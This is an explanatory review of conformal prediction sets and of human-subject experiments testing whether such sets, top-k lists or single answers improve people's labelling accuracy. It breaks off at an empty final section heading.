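# Do people make better decisions when shown conformal prediction sets?

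## What is a conformal prediction set, and how could it help someone decide?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for expressing how uncertain a predictive model is. The model gives a list of candidate answers for each case, called a prediction set, instead of a single answer. The user decides in advance how often the list may miss the right answer, and past cases with known answers determine how long each list has to be. Coverage is the share of cases in which the list contains the right answer. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Craig Saunders published the basic guarantee in 1999. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it is attractive because it assumes nothing about the model and very little about the data.

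Researchers long judged these sets by their coverage and length, and only more recently began asking whether they help people. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) noted in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* that none of the earlier studies they reviewed had involved a human expert.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a telehealth doctor who judges a skin condition from a photograph. Suppose an image model has processed the same photograph. The doctor's screen could show one diagnosis, say eczema, either alone or with a confidence score of 0.55. It could instead show the model's three highest-scored diagnoses, called a top-3 list, or a prediction set, which might contain eczema and psoriasis for this patient and only eczema for the next.

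A diagnosis alone doesn't show the doctor when to doubt it. A confidence score can be an unreliable guide, because a neural network's scores need not match how often its answers are right. Diagnoses with a score of 0.55, for example, might be correct 40% of the time. A top-k list offers alternatives by showing the k highest-scored answers, with k the same for every case. But as Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, the list is the same length for an obvious case and a baffling one, and the user has to accept whatever error rate a given k produces. A prediction set varies in length, and a longer one signals more uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether one member is more credible than another.

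In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) stress that a doctor can use a prediction set to rule out diagnoses. Even if a stomach ache is the most likely explanation, the doctor may care more about excluding stomach cancer. Hullman and colleagues collect reports from earlier studies of how people used prediction sets. Some people formed their own judgement and then checked whether it was in the set, while others considered only the options in the set. The coverage guarantee has no bearing on which approach a person takes.

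### Building a set

Suppose a clinic sets aside 99 photographs that were not used to train the model, each with a diagnosis established by biopsy. These are the calibration cases. For each photograph, the clinic computes a score by subtracting from one the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021), a tutorial, begins with this simple score. If the model gave the true diagnosis a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.1. If it gave a probability of only 0.05, the score is 0.95. High scores therefore mark the cases where the model was badly wrong.

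The clinic then sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and picks an error rate, alpha, of 0.1. The threshold is the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − alpha)⌉, where n is the number of calibration cases and the brackets mean rounding up. Here the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set for each new case contains every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.8, which means every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 0.2.

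Suppose a model assigns probabilities to four possible conditions for each of two new patients. For one patient, it gives 0.95 to the first condition and splits the remaining 0.05 among the others, so the prediction set has one member. For the other patient, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and the set has two members.

A weaker model would have produced more high scores on the calibration cases. If the 90th smallest had been 0.96, every condition with a probability of at least 0.04 would enter, and the second patient's list would contain all four conditions. That list would be certain to include the right answer but would give the doctor no information. Asking for 95% coverage can also lengthen lists but never shortens them, because the threshold moves to the 95th smallest score. With dozens of possible conditions, there may be none that reaches 0.2, and the simple rule then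 gives an empty list. Practical versions usually require at least one label.

The 90% guarantee needs one assumption, that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the order of the 99 old cases and the new one would not change their joint probabilities. Roughly, the new patient comes from the same pool as the old ones. The new patient's true diagnosis also has a score, though it is still unknown. If the cases are exchangeable, that score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. Leaving ties aside, it therefore has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the true diagnosis. This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even random scores would give valid coverage, though the sets would be useless.

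The 90% coverage is an average over possible sets of calibration cases as well as over patients. With 99 calibration cases, the formula in the tutorial implies that coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so one clinic could easily have 87% coverage and another 93%. With 1,000 cases, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

Exchangeability fails when the clinic changes its cameras or starts to see patients with a different mix of conditions. This is called distribution shift, and it can void the coverage guarantee. Recalibrating on cases from the new setting restores it. Angelopoulos and colleagues took classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and recalibrated them on a second, harder collection. Coverage stayed at 90%, but for one widely used network the average set grew from 2.1 labels to 5.7.

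### What the 90% leaves open

Coverage is an average over all cases, so it can differ between groups. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example: if 90% of patients belong to group A and 10% to group B, a procedure whose sets always include the correct answer for group A and never for group B has 90% coverage. Without further assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual case. Some methods guarantee it for each of several named groups, but they need more data.

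The two skin patients show the same problem on a small scale. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, the one-member set contains the correct diagnosis 95% of the time and the two-member set 85% of the time, but the doctor sees "90%" beside both. Specialists can misread the percentage too. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains a set of two diseases as if the 95% coverage applied to that one patient.

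Several of the experiments with people used a variant called RAPS (regularized adaptive prediction sets), which adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability passes a calibrated threshold. It also applies a penalty for each label beyond a chosen number, so that a long tail of tiny, unreliable probabilities does not enlarge the set.

Angelopoulos and colleagues, who devised RAPS, compared it with the simple score on 20,000 ImageNet photographs, with a target of 90% overall coverage for both methods. They sorted the photographs by where the true label ranked in the model's predictions.

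| Position of the true label in the model's ranking | Photographs | Simple score: coverage (average set size) | RAPS with a light penalty: coverage (average set size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 15,668 | 1.00 (1.5) | 0.95 (3.8) |
| 2nd or 3rd | 2,578 | 0.81 (2.6) | 0.78 (10.5) |
| 4th to 6th | 717 | 0.23 (3.0) | 0.68 (19.7) |
| 7th to 10th | 334 | 0.00 (2.9) | 0.63 (24.9) |
| 11th to 100th | 622 | 0.00 (2.7) | 0.51 (34.1) |
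| Below 100th | 81 | 0.00 (2.4) | 0.00 (51.6) |

Some of this slope is unavoidable, because a short list of the model's top-ranked labels will contain the true label only when the model ranks it highly. But the simple score's lists barely lengthen as the photographs get harder, so a reader would get little warning that a photograph is hard. With a light penalty, RAPS produces lists that do lengthen on hard photographs and cover them far better, but these lists run to 20 or 30 labels, which few people would want to read. A heavier penalty shortens the lists but also reduces coverage on the hardest photographs. When tuned for length, RAPS averaged 2.1 labels on the same network, compared with 2.6 for fixed-length lists with the same coverage.

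### From coverage to correct decisions

The clinic cares about the doctor's final answer, and a short piece of arithmetic connects that to coverage. Divide all cases into those where the right answer is in the set and those where it is missing. Call the share of cases with the right answer in the set c, which is the coverage. Let s be how often the doctor picks the right answer when it is there, and r how often the doctor finds it anyway when it is not. Then

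accuracy = c × s + (1 − c) × r

This holds for any list and any person, top-k lists included, because it only adds up the two ways of being right. With c = 0.95, s = 0.88 and r = 0.2, accuracy is 0.836 + 0.010 = 0.846. The doctor is wrong in 15.4% of cases, and in 11.4% the right answer was in the set and the doctor chose something else. Only 4% are cases where the set missed and the doctor failed to make up for it. (A rule that the doctor must choose from the set would make r zero and accuracy 0.836, if s stayed the same.)

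Raising coverage can therefore backfire. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a trade-off in which coverage determines how often the system misleads the expert, and set size determines how hard the remaining choice is. Suppose the clinic moves from 95% to 99% coverage. The lists get longer, the doctor has more wrong answers to choose from, and s drops from 0.88 to 0.84. Accuracy is now 0.99 × 0.84 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.834, which is lower than before. The change would have improved accuracy only if s had stayed above roughly 0.853. Lowering coverage to 90%, with s at 0.93 and r unchanged, gives an accuracy of 0.857. Only an experiment can show whether real doctors' values of s change like this.

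Straitouri and colleagues predict s without an experiment by starting from the mistakes an expert makes alone. For example, when a patient has eczema, a doctor choosing among four conditions might answer eczema 60% of the time, psoriasis 25%, ringworm 10% and melanoma 5%. Their model assumes that removing options leaves the proportions among the rest unchanged. If the list contained only eczema and psoriasis, the doctor would then be right 0.60/0.85 of the time, or about 71%. With eczema and ringworm, the figure would be 86%, and with all three conditions, 63%. In this model, the doctor's accuracy therefore depends on which wrong answers are on the list as well as how many there are.

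*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) proves by example that a set with good coverage need not be the best set to show someone. In the example, three labels have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The expert guesses at random when the first label is the truth, and otherwise confuses the truth only with the first label. The best list under the must-choose rule leaves out the first label, even though it is the most probable. Coverage falls to 0.60, but s rises to 1, so accuracy is 0.60. The best conformal set lists all three labels, with coverage of 1 and accuracy of about 0.49. The example is artificial, and finding the best list requires knowing the expert's confusions in advance.

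A little evidence from human participants suggests that longer sets reduce accuracy even at the same target coverage. Cresswell and colleagues asked participants to name the emotion in Reddit comments, using RAPS sets with the same target coverage but different lengths. Accuracy was 59.1% when sets averaged 2.49 labels and 56.9% when they averaged 2.77. This is suggestive at best, because each figure has a margin of error of more than a percentage point and the comparison was not part of the registered plan. The 59.1% accuracy may be more informative than the difference. Coverage on that task was about 92%, so by the identity s was at most about 0.64, and most errors occurred when the set contained the right emotion.

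### What an experiment can compare

A sentence like "prediction sets help" needs a comparison to mean anything, and the choice of comparison changes the question.

Comparing people who see prediction sets with people who get no help tests only whether the sets are useful at all. If the sets improve decisions, that doesn't show that the conformal method caused the improvement, because almost any decent hint from a good model might have the same effect. Comparing sets with a single answer tests whether seeing alternatives helps more than seeing one best guess. It matters whether the single answer comes with a confidence score, since the score also signals uncertainty. Showing that sets work better than an answer without a score doesn't establish that they work better than an answer with one.

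Top-k lists, which have a fixed length, are the closest comparison for conformal sets. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared conformal sets with top-k predictions and with no predictions in an experiment with 600 people. Cresswell and colleagues also matched coverage as closely as they could, by setting alpha for the conformal sets to the rate at which the model's top-3 list missed the right answer on calibration data. They hid the model's scores and ranking in both conditions, so the remaining difference was whether the length was fixed or varied. As they acknowledge, a difference in results could still have two explanations, because the conformal sets were both shorter on average and more informative about difficulty.

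The last comparison is with the model alone. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines complementarity as a person and a model together having a lower error than either has alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses "human augmentation" for beating the unaided person and reserves "synergy", its term for complementarity, for beating the model as well. If the doctor is right 80% of the time alone and 84.6% with sets, the sets help. But if the model's top answer is right 88% of the time, the clinic would get more correct diagnoses by using the model alone. This happened in the emotion task, where the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, well above the accuracy of the people who had its sets.

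To beat the model, people have to replace its wrong top answers with right ones more often than they abandon its right ones. If the doctor and the model get the same photographs wrong, neither can correct many of the other's mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows mathematically that accuracy alone does not guarantee a gain. Complementarity is also a modest standard in that, as Ferrario and colleagues observe, a poor doctor and a poor model can meet it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. They add that nobody can check it until the true answers are known.

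These comparisons usually count correct answers, which is a crude way to judge decisions. If a mole's features suggest melanoma, a doctor who treats it as melanoma has decided well, even if the biopsy shows something harmless. Hullman and colleagues make this objection and add that a missed melanoma does far more harm than a needless referral, though both count as one error when measuring accuracy. Zhang and colleagues went slightly further than counting correct answers by also measuring how far a chosen label was from the true one in a hierarchy of categories.

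## Do sets raise accuracy compared with no help or a fixed-length list?

In an early experiment with human participants, prediction sets made people trust the model more but did not make them more accurate. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, recruited 30 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and split them into two groups of 15. Everyone labelled the same 18 pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. One group saw the model's best guess for each picture, without a confidence score, and the other saw a RAPS set with 90% target coverage.

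People shown sets and people shown single guesses both labelled 76% of the pictures correctly. On a ten-point scale, those shown sets rated their trust in the model higher (8.0 against 5.9) and found the suggestions more useful (6.9 against 5.4). Because the groups were small, the margin of error on the accuracy difference is about seven percentage points, so a modest gain or loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

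The team hand-picked the pictures so that, at each of three difficulty levels, two of the six had a wrong best guess but a set containing the right label. The single guesses were therefore wrong about as often as the model's guesses are in general, but all 18 sets contained the right label, although with 90% coverage about two would be expected to miss it. Cresswell and colleagues argue that because of this selection the experiment doesn't count as a randomized controlled trial. The selection should have favoured the sets, which makes the lack of any accuracy gain more surprising. The high trust ratings also came from people who never saw a set that missed the right label.

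Babbar and colleagues were also concerned about long sets. A standard CIFAR-100 model combined with an older conformal method produced sets of more than 15 labels for one picture in five. To shorten the sets, they pass some cases to the person with no suggestions. The model learns an extra output, "defer", from data on which cases a person tends to get right. They then remove the deferred cases from the calibration data, so the coverage guarantee applies only to the remaining cases. The model tends to do better on those, so the sets can be shorter. In a simulation with an artificial expert who was right 70% of the time, deferring 20% of the pictures cut the average RAPS set from 3.75 labels to 2.36.

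They tested this scheme on 60 people with 15 new pictures. Accuracy was 76% with deferral and 67% with ordinary sets, but the choice of pictures again favoured deferral. For 12 of them, both methods' sets contained the right label and the deferral scheme's set was shorter. Accuracy on these was 88% with deferral and 81% with ordinary sets, a borderline result. For the other three, the ordinary set missed the right label and the deferral scheme showed no set. People who saw the misleading sets chose a wrong label from them 93% of the time. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that shorter lists help and strong evidence that a wrong list can hurt, but it doesn't show how much deferral would improve accuracy on a typical selection of pictures.

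### A trial with matched coverage

Cresswell and colleagues registered their trial in advance and drew the test cases at random. The main trial had 450 paid participants, with 50 in each combination of three tasks and three conditions: no help, a top-3 list or a RAPS set. None of the tasks required more than fluent English.

- **ObjectNet:** photographs of everyday objects from deliberately awkward viewpoints, in 20 categories. Each photograph appeared for only 0.22 seconds, to make the task harder.
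- **GoEmotions:** Reddit comments to sort into ten categories, such as gratitude, annoyance and neutral.
- **Few-NERD:** Wikipedia sentences with one name highlighted. Participants chose its type from 20 options, such as athlete, company or body of water.

Participants practised on 20 examples and then judged 100 photographs or 50 texts, with a bonus for correct answers. All possible labels stayed on the screen, so participants could pick one the model had not suggested. One GoEmotions screen, for example, showed a friendly comment, three suggestions (admiration, approval and optimism) and a statement that the answer was among them with 92% probability. After each response, participants saw the right answer, which was optimism in this example.

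On calibration data, the top-3 list missed the right answer 6.5% of the time for ObjectNet, 8.5% for GoEmotions and 2.1% for Few-NERD. The conformal sets used these as their target error rates.

| Task | Model's top answer correct | Top-3 coverage | Conformal coverage | Average conformal set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| GoEmotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
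| Few-NERD | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

On two tasks, conformal sets and fixed-length lists contained the right answer about equally often. On GoEmotions, the conformal sets contained the right emotion 2.6 percentage points less often than the top-3 lists, which if anything put the sets at a disadvantage.

People shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown top-3 lists on all three tasks. The next table gives the p-values, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two kinds of help were equivalent.

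| Comparison | ObjectNet | GoEmotions | Few-NERD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: top-3 list above no help | 0.1 | <0.0001 | 0.003 |
| Accuracy: conformal set above no help | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Accuracy: conformal set above top-3 list | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| Time: top-3 list against no help | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Time: conformal set against no help | 0.1 | 0.3 | <0.0001 |
| Time: conformal set against top-3 list | 0.3 | 0.5 | <0.0001 |

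People were moderately more accurate with conformal sets than with top-3 lists. Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two group averages by the spread among individuals, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.7. With a d of 0.4, a randomly chosen person with conformal sets would outscore a randomly chosen person with top-3 lists about 61% of the time, and with a d of 0.7, about 69%. On GoEmotions, where d was lowest, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with top-3 lists.

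On GoEmotions, most of the benefit appears to have come from having any list at all. The p-values and margins of error imply that people without help got roughly 48% right. On that estimate, a plain top-3 list added about seven percentage points and the conformal set about four more. On ObjectNet, only the conformal sets had a clear benefit over no help; the top-3 list did not.

The accuracy tests were one-sided, so they could detect only improvements. A two-sided test would double the GoEmotions p-value to about 0.04, which is not very convincing alone, but a fluke on all three tasks is unlikely. The team also departed from its registered plan by replacing a Twitter dataset with Few-NERD, after finding many tweets that were not in English, and by using pairwise tests instead of a single analysis of variance. The reason for changing the dataset is good, and the change of test probably matters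 little because most of the p-values are so small.

Response times showed no consistent pattern. Conformal sets clearly saved time only on Few-NERD. On GoEmotions, people without help were the fastest on average, although that difference could be due to chance. Suggestions can narrow the search, but they also take time to read.

### Most of the advantage came from one-item sets

Of another 150 people recruited for follow-up experiments, 50 repeated the GoEmotions task with a less carefully tuned version of RAPS. This version produced the longer sets and 56.9% accuracy mentioned earlier. The drop from 59.1% could be chance, but 56.9% is also close to the 55.4% accuracy with top-3 lists. Conformal sets may therefore have little advantage over a fixed-length list unless they are tuned to be short.

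For sets of any given size, people did about equally well with both versions. But the less tuned version produced fewer one-item sets, which people did best with.

The other 100 people did the ObjectNet task with a weaker image model, half with top-3 lists and half with conformal sets. This model's top answer was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the stronger model, and the matched error rate was 19.5% instead of 6.5%. People with conformal sets were much more accurate with the stronger model than with the weaker one. People with top-3 lists improved less, even though coverage rose by a similar amount for both. With either model, participants chose answers from the conformal sets at close to the coverage rate, so a change in reliance doesn't seem to explain the difference in improvement. The stronger model produced many more one-item sets, while the top-3 lists had three items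 however confident the model was.

On all three tasks, conformal sets had their largest advantage over the other kinds of help, and saved the most time, when they contained one item. People without help also did better on these cases, because the same cases tended to be hard for people and models. The sets therefore helped less on difficult cases, where a person might want help more. Cresswell and colleagues had not planned these breakdowns and report them without significance tests.

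A one-item set differs from a single answer only in the coverage statement beside it, so it is unfortunate that no group in the trial saw only the model's best answer for every case, with or without a confidence score. A much simpler display, which gave one answer when the model's score was high and three otherwise, might have worked as well as the sets. Babbar and colleagues compared sets with single answers, but their experiment was too small to show whether either was better.

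### Shorter lists or information about uncertainty?

The trial can't show whether conformal sets did better than top-3 lists because they were shorter on average, because their length indicated difficulty, or both. Even people who never noticed what the length meant would have had fewer wrong answers to reject.

The GoEmotions results are compatible with length being the whole explanation. People were 59.1% accurate with the original conformal sets, which averaged 2.49 labels, 56.9% accurate with the less tuned sets, which averaged 2.77, and 55.4% accurate with top-3 lists. Accuracy fell by roughly seven percentage points per extra label, and people shown top-3 lists were about as accurate as expected from the lists' length alone. The length of a top-3 list carries no information about uncertainty, so if that information had a large separate effect, accuracy with these lists should have been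 noticeably lower. But three noisy averages can't settle the matter, and besides being longer on average, fewer of the less tuned sets had only one item.

A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same top-3 lists and tell only half of the participants when the model was unsure, so that any difference would come from the information about uncertainty. Another option is to compare top-2 lists with conformal sets that average two labels, although the conformal sets would probably have higher coverage. If people benefit from the information about uncertainty, a plain warning next to a fixed list might be enough, but if they benefit from short lists, the effort should go into better models and tuning.

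### The model alone was often better

On ObjectNet, people shown conformal sets were more accurate than both people without help and the model's top answer (complementarity). Even people without help beat the model's 83.3% accuracy, though they saw each photograph for less than a quarter of a second.

On the other two tasks, the model alone was more accurate than every group of participants. On GoEmotions, it was eight percentage points more accurate than even the participants shown conformal sets.

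Participants couldn't just accept the model's first choice every time, because the ranking was hidden and the suggestions appeared in the same order as in the full menu. They knew the first choice only when the set had one item. This probably lowered accuracy with either kind of list, so the result doesn't show that people would be less accurate than the model if they could see its full output.

The model outperformed people only on the two tasks where it had trained on labelled examples from the same dataset. The ObjectNet model had no such training. This training matters most for GoEmotions, where the "right" emotion is whatever the dataset's annotators chose. The model had learned from thousands of their judgements, while participants had only 20 practice comments, so some of its advantage may come from familiarity with the annotators' habits.

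Sets can also raise accuracy on average while lowering it for some kinds of object. The ObjectNet model's accuracy varied widely between categories, while unaided people were more consistent. The model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, and people with conformal sets tended to do worse on these than people without help. The model was better than unaided people at recognising backpacks, books, candles and sandals, and people with sets did better on these than people without help, sometimes beating the model too. Each category had only about 250 responses per group, and the team did not test these differences for significance. Still, sets with 94% coverage overall can contain the right answer much less often for a particular kind of object, and participants were not warned which kinds those were.

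### Later trials

The closest thing to a replication is *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same team. They recruited 600 new people for three new tasks: identifying occupations from photographs, identifying them from short biographies, and recognising emotions in recordings of actors. Different groups saw no suggestions, one of two kinds of conformal set, or a set from a non-conformal method called average-k. All sets had a target coverage of 90%.

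Standard conformal sets again improved accuracy compared with no help. On the biographies and recordings, they raised the odds of a correct answer by between 34% and 63%, depending on the task and the gender of the person described or speaking. Someone who is right 60% of the time without help would then be right 67% to 71% of the time. On the photographs, the estimates ranged from 6% to 34% across four age groups, and only one was significant at the usual 5% level. The gains were unequal across demographic groups, which was the trial's main subject.

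The average-k sets help show what the conformal method itself contributes. They raised the odds by 30% to 91% on the biographies and recordings, much like the conformal sets, and by a statistically uncertain 7% to 19% on the photographs. The similarity is not very surprising, because average-k sets and the simplest conformal sets both include every label whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold. Average-k differs mainly in choosing the threshold to give a certain average length, which the team then adjusted until coverage was near 90%, and in lacking the formal guarantee. The trial gives little reason to think that the guarantee itself makes people more accurate. The benefit seems to come from having a reasonably short list from a decent model, though the guarantee may still matter to whoever has to choose and defend an error rate.

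This second trial replicates the benefit over no help, but it had no fixed-length lists and so could not test the benefit over top-3 lists. No independent team appears to have repeated the matched comparison by late 2026. The most relevant outside result, from the 600-person image-labelling trial by Zhang and colleagues, is less favourable. Conformal sets had little advantage on ordinary images over a single answer or a top-10 list, according to Jessica Hullman (2024), whose laboratory ran the trial, in the blog post *conformal prediction and people*. That trial used much longer sets and displayed the model's scores beside the single answers and top-10 lists. A year later, Hullman and colleagues still described the value of conformal sets for human decisions as elusive. Research has also moved on to trained professionals. *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Famiglini, Campagner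 and Cabitza, 2025) studied set-valued advice for physicians reading heart traces.

### What stronger models would change

The Cresswell trials used old models. The image model, CLIP, dates from 2021, and the text models in the first trial build on RoBERTa, from 2019. At the same coverage, a stronger model would produce more one-item sets, which helped people most.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) gives an idea of how large this effect can be, although it had no human participants. It compared two language models, Qwen and the less accurate Jais, on multiple-choice medical questions. At 90% coverage, Qwen gave one-item sets for 23% of the English questions and Jais for 1%. Qwen listed every option for 25% of the questions and Jais for 55%.

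One-item sets were sometimes less reliable than their stated coverage suggests. Qwen's one-item sets contained the right answer 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic, even though coverage over all questions was close to 90% in both languages. Longer sets raised the overall figure, since a set that lists every option always contains the right answer. People who learn to treat a one-item set as certain would be wrong on about one in five of those sets in Arabic.

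With a strong enough model, the sets may stop being informative unless the target coverage also rises. Suppose a model's top answer is right 97% of the time and the target is 95%. Showing only the top answer already exceeds the target, so a method tuned for short sets would rarely add alternatives. The person would see one answer nearly every time, with no warning about the 3% of cases where it is wrong. Raising the target to 99% would bring back longer sets for some doubtful cases.

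It would also be harder for people to improve on such a model. In 1,000 cases, the model would make 30 mistakes. Someone who corrected ten of them would beat the model only if they overruled fewer than ten (about 1%) of its 970 right answers. On Few-NERD, the model's top answer was right only 91.1% of the time, and people shown its conformal sets still did worse than the model alone.

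## Do sets still help when they are long or the case is unfamiliar?

The main trial by Cresswell and colleagues tested short sets on familiar kinds of cases. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas, Kamali and Hullman used a task that was harder for both the people and the model. It had 1,000 possible labels, so some sets contained dozens of them, and three-quarters of the images had a kind of damage that the calibration images lacked.

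The team recruited 600 people in the United States through Prolific, analysed the answers of 599, and gave each person 16 photographs from ImageNet to label. Each person saw one of four displays:

- no prediction
- the model's top answer with its confidence score
- a top-10 list with a score for each label
- a RAPS set with 95% target coverage, running from most to least probable but without scores

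Participants could choose any of the 1,000 labels, including ones the model had not suggested, by typing a keyword or browsing a tree of categories. They earned $4 plus 25 cents for each correct label. The team recorded whether each answer was right and how many steps separated it from the right label in the tree. By this second measure, confusing two breeds of terrier is a smaller error than labeling a terrier as a teapot.

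The model's top answer was right for 82.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. To create unfamiliar cases, the team tried 15 kinds of artificial corruption and kept the five that lowered its accuracy most: snow, frost and three kinds of blur, all at maximum severity. Each participant saw four uncorrupted images and twelve corrupted ones.

Half of the 80 images were "easy", meaning the model gave the true label a probability of at least about 49%, and half were "hard". Within each half, the team chose equal numbers of images with smaller and larger sets. This made eight groups of ten images.

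This design suits a test of long sets, but it doesn't resemble ordinary use. More than half of the uncorrupted photographs in the wider collection had sets of at most one label, and the team deliberately limited how many of these photographs it used. The test therefore included few of the one-item sets that helped people most in the Cresswell trial. In real use, nobody could sort cases into easy and hard this way, because that requires knowing the right answer, and the user sees only how long the set is.

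### A small advantage that depends on the mix of images

People without help labelled 41% of the images correctly. Accuracy was 63% with single answers, 64% with top-10 lists and 66% with conformal sets. All three displays helped a lot, and their effects differed little on average. They differed more when the corrupted images were separated from the rest.

| Images | No help | Top answer with score | Top-10 list with scores | Conformal set | Model alone |
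|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 53% | 74% | 76% | 73% | 73% |
| Corrupted | 38% | 59% | 59% | 63% | 52% |

Unlike the Cresswell trial, this one had a group that saw single answers, and that group did as well as the group with sets on uncorrupted images. Sets did better overall because 75% of the images were corrupted. By these rounded figures, sets and top-10 lists would tie if about 43% of the images were corrupted, and top-10 lists would do better below that. Sets and single answers would tie at about 20%.

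On corrupted images, people with any of the three displays were more accurate than both the model and people without help. But on uncorrupted images, no display brought people close to the 82.5% accuracy that the model achieves on the whole collection. The model scored as low as 73% on the uncorrupted images only because half of the test images were hard.

Zhang and colleagues describe the advantages of sets as relatively small and ask whether the calibration images would be more useful as extra training data. But about 1,000 images are usually enough for calibration, so most of the 25,000 they used could have gone to training without giving up the sets.

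### Longer sets on ordinary images

On hard uncorrupted images, people with sets were right 74.2% of the time when the sets were smaller, averaging about 8 labels, and 52.8% of the time when they were larger, averaging about 51. (The paper's text gives sizes of 2.6 and 19.5 for these results, but its table of test images lists those sizes for the easy images.) In each group, nine of the ten sets contained the right label, so the longer lists were just as likely to include it. The team attributes the difference to effort, since a person with 51 suggestions has many wrong ones to reject and may settle for a plausible one before reaching the right one.

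Some of the drop probably comes from the images themselves. Even people without help did worse on the images with larger sets, where their answers were 3.8 steps from the truth on average, compared with 2.4 on the others. The experiment can't separate the effect of the image from the effect of the set's length, because the image determined the length. A cleaner test would show some people a short set and others a long set for the same image.

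For the ten images where the sets averaged 8 labels, the sets were about as long as the top-10 lists. The top-10 lists contained the right label for all ten images and the sets for nine, yet people were right 64.5% of the time with top-10 lists and 74.2% with sets. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, neither length nor coverage explains it, but the scores shown on the top-10 lists might. The model's top answer was wrong for six of the ten images, so on those lists the highest score was next to a wrong label.

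### Results on corrupted images

Sets had both their best and their worst results on the corrupted images. The table below shows how often each display contained the right label, then how often people answered correctly.

| Corrupted images | Average set size | Right label shown (top-1, top-10, set) | No help | Top-1 | Top-10 | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 or 28 | 100%, 100%, 100% | about 38% | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
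| Hard, smaller sets | 30 | 0%, 60%, 90% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, larger sets | 91 | 10%, 20%, 90% | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The 38% is an estimate derived from the averages for people without help. The other accuracy figures come from the team's statistical model, typically with margins of about four or five percentage points. Those margins account for differences between participants but not between images. Each of the hard rows is based on only ten images, so a different ten might have given noticeably different results.

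On the easy images, every display contained the right label, so accuracy depended only on whether people picked it. They picked it about nine times in ten when it was the only suggestion and about eight times in ten when it was in a set. People shown sets were still roughly twice as accurate as people without help, but sets were the least useful of the three displays.

Set length could partly explain this result. The 79.5% covers both size groups, whose sets averaged 5 and 28 labels. The overall average was about 17, which is longer than a top-10 list. Zhang and colleagues find the result puzzling because they compare the top-10 lists with the average of 5. Length is unlikely to be the full explanation, though, because the two groups' results looked similar enough for the team to pool them.

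The scores may also explain the difference, because the top-10 list showed them and the set only ranked the labels. For an easy image, a person with the list saw a high score beside the right answer and low scores beside the rest, and could choose without considering the other labels.

On hard images, the scores could do the opposite. The top answer was wrong for 19 of the 20 hard corrupted images, so a person who trusted the highest score would nearly always be wrong. In the group with smaller sets, people who saw a single answer were less accurate than people who saw no predictions (16.9% against 23.6%). Scores may help when the model is right and hurt when it is wrong. This explanation also fits the uncorrupted images, but the experiment can't confirm it because the displays also differed in length and coverage. It didn't test a conformal set with scores or a top-10 list without them.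 Zhang and colleagues suggest testing top-k lists with scores corrected to match how often the model is right.

On hard images, coverage may matter more than scores. The sets grew to about 30 and 91 labels and contained the right label for nine images in ten, while the top-10 lists contained it for six in ten and two in ten. Because the sets were so much longer, their advantage here is weak evidence for the conformal method itself. A fixed list of 30 or 90 labels might have done as well on these images, though it would have been far too long for the easy ones. The conformal method is useful because it lengthened the list only where the model was unsure.

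The strangest result is in the last row, where accuracy with sets was slightly higher with 91 labels than with 30. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger sets did not reduce accuracy on corrupted images. But people without help were right on 52.2% of the images with larger sets and only 23.6% of those with smaller sets. Compared with no help, the smaller sets added about 21 percentage points and the larger sets added nothing. The images that confused the model most were evidently not the hardest for people. The team has no firm explanation, but a few recognisable objects among the ten images could be enough to cause this.

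The top-10 lists lowered accuracy on those images to 30.1%, 22 percentage points below that of people who saw no predictions. The lists contained the right label for only two of the ten images, so at least a third of the correct answers from people who saw them must have been labels they found themselves.

### Why coverage might not survive another shift

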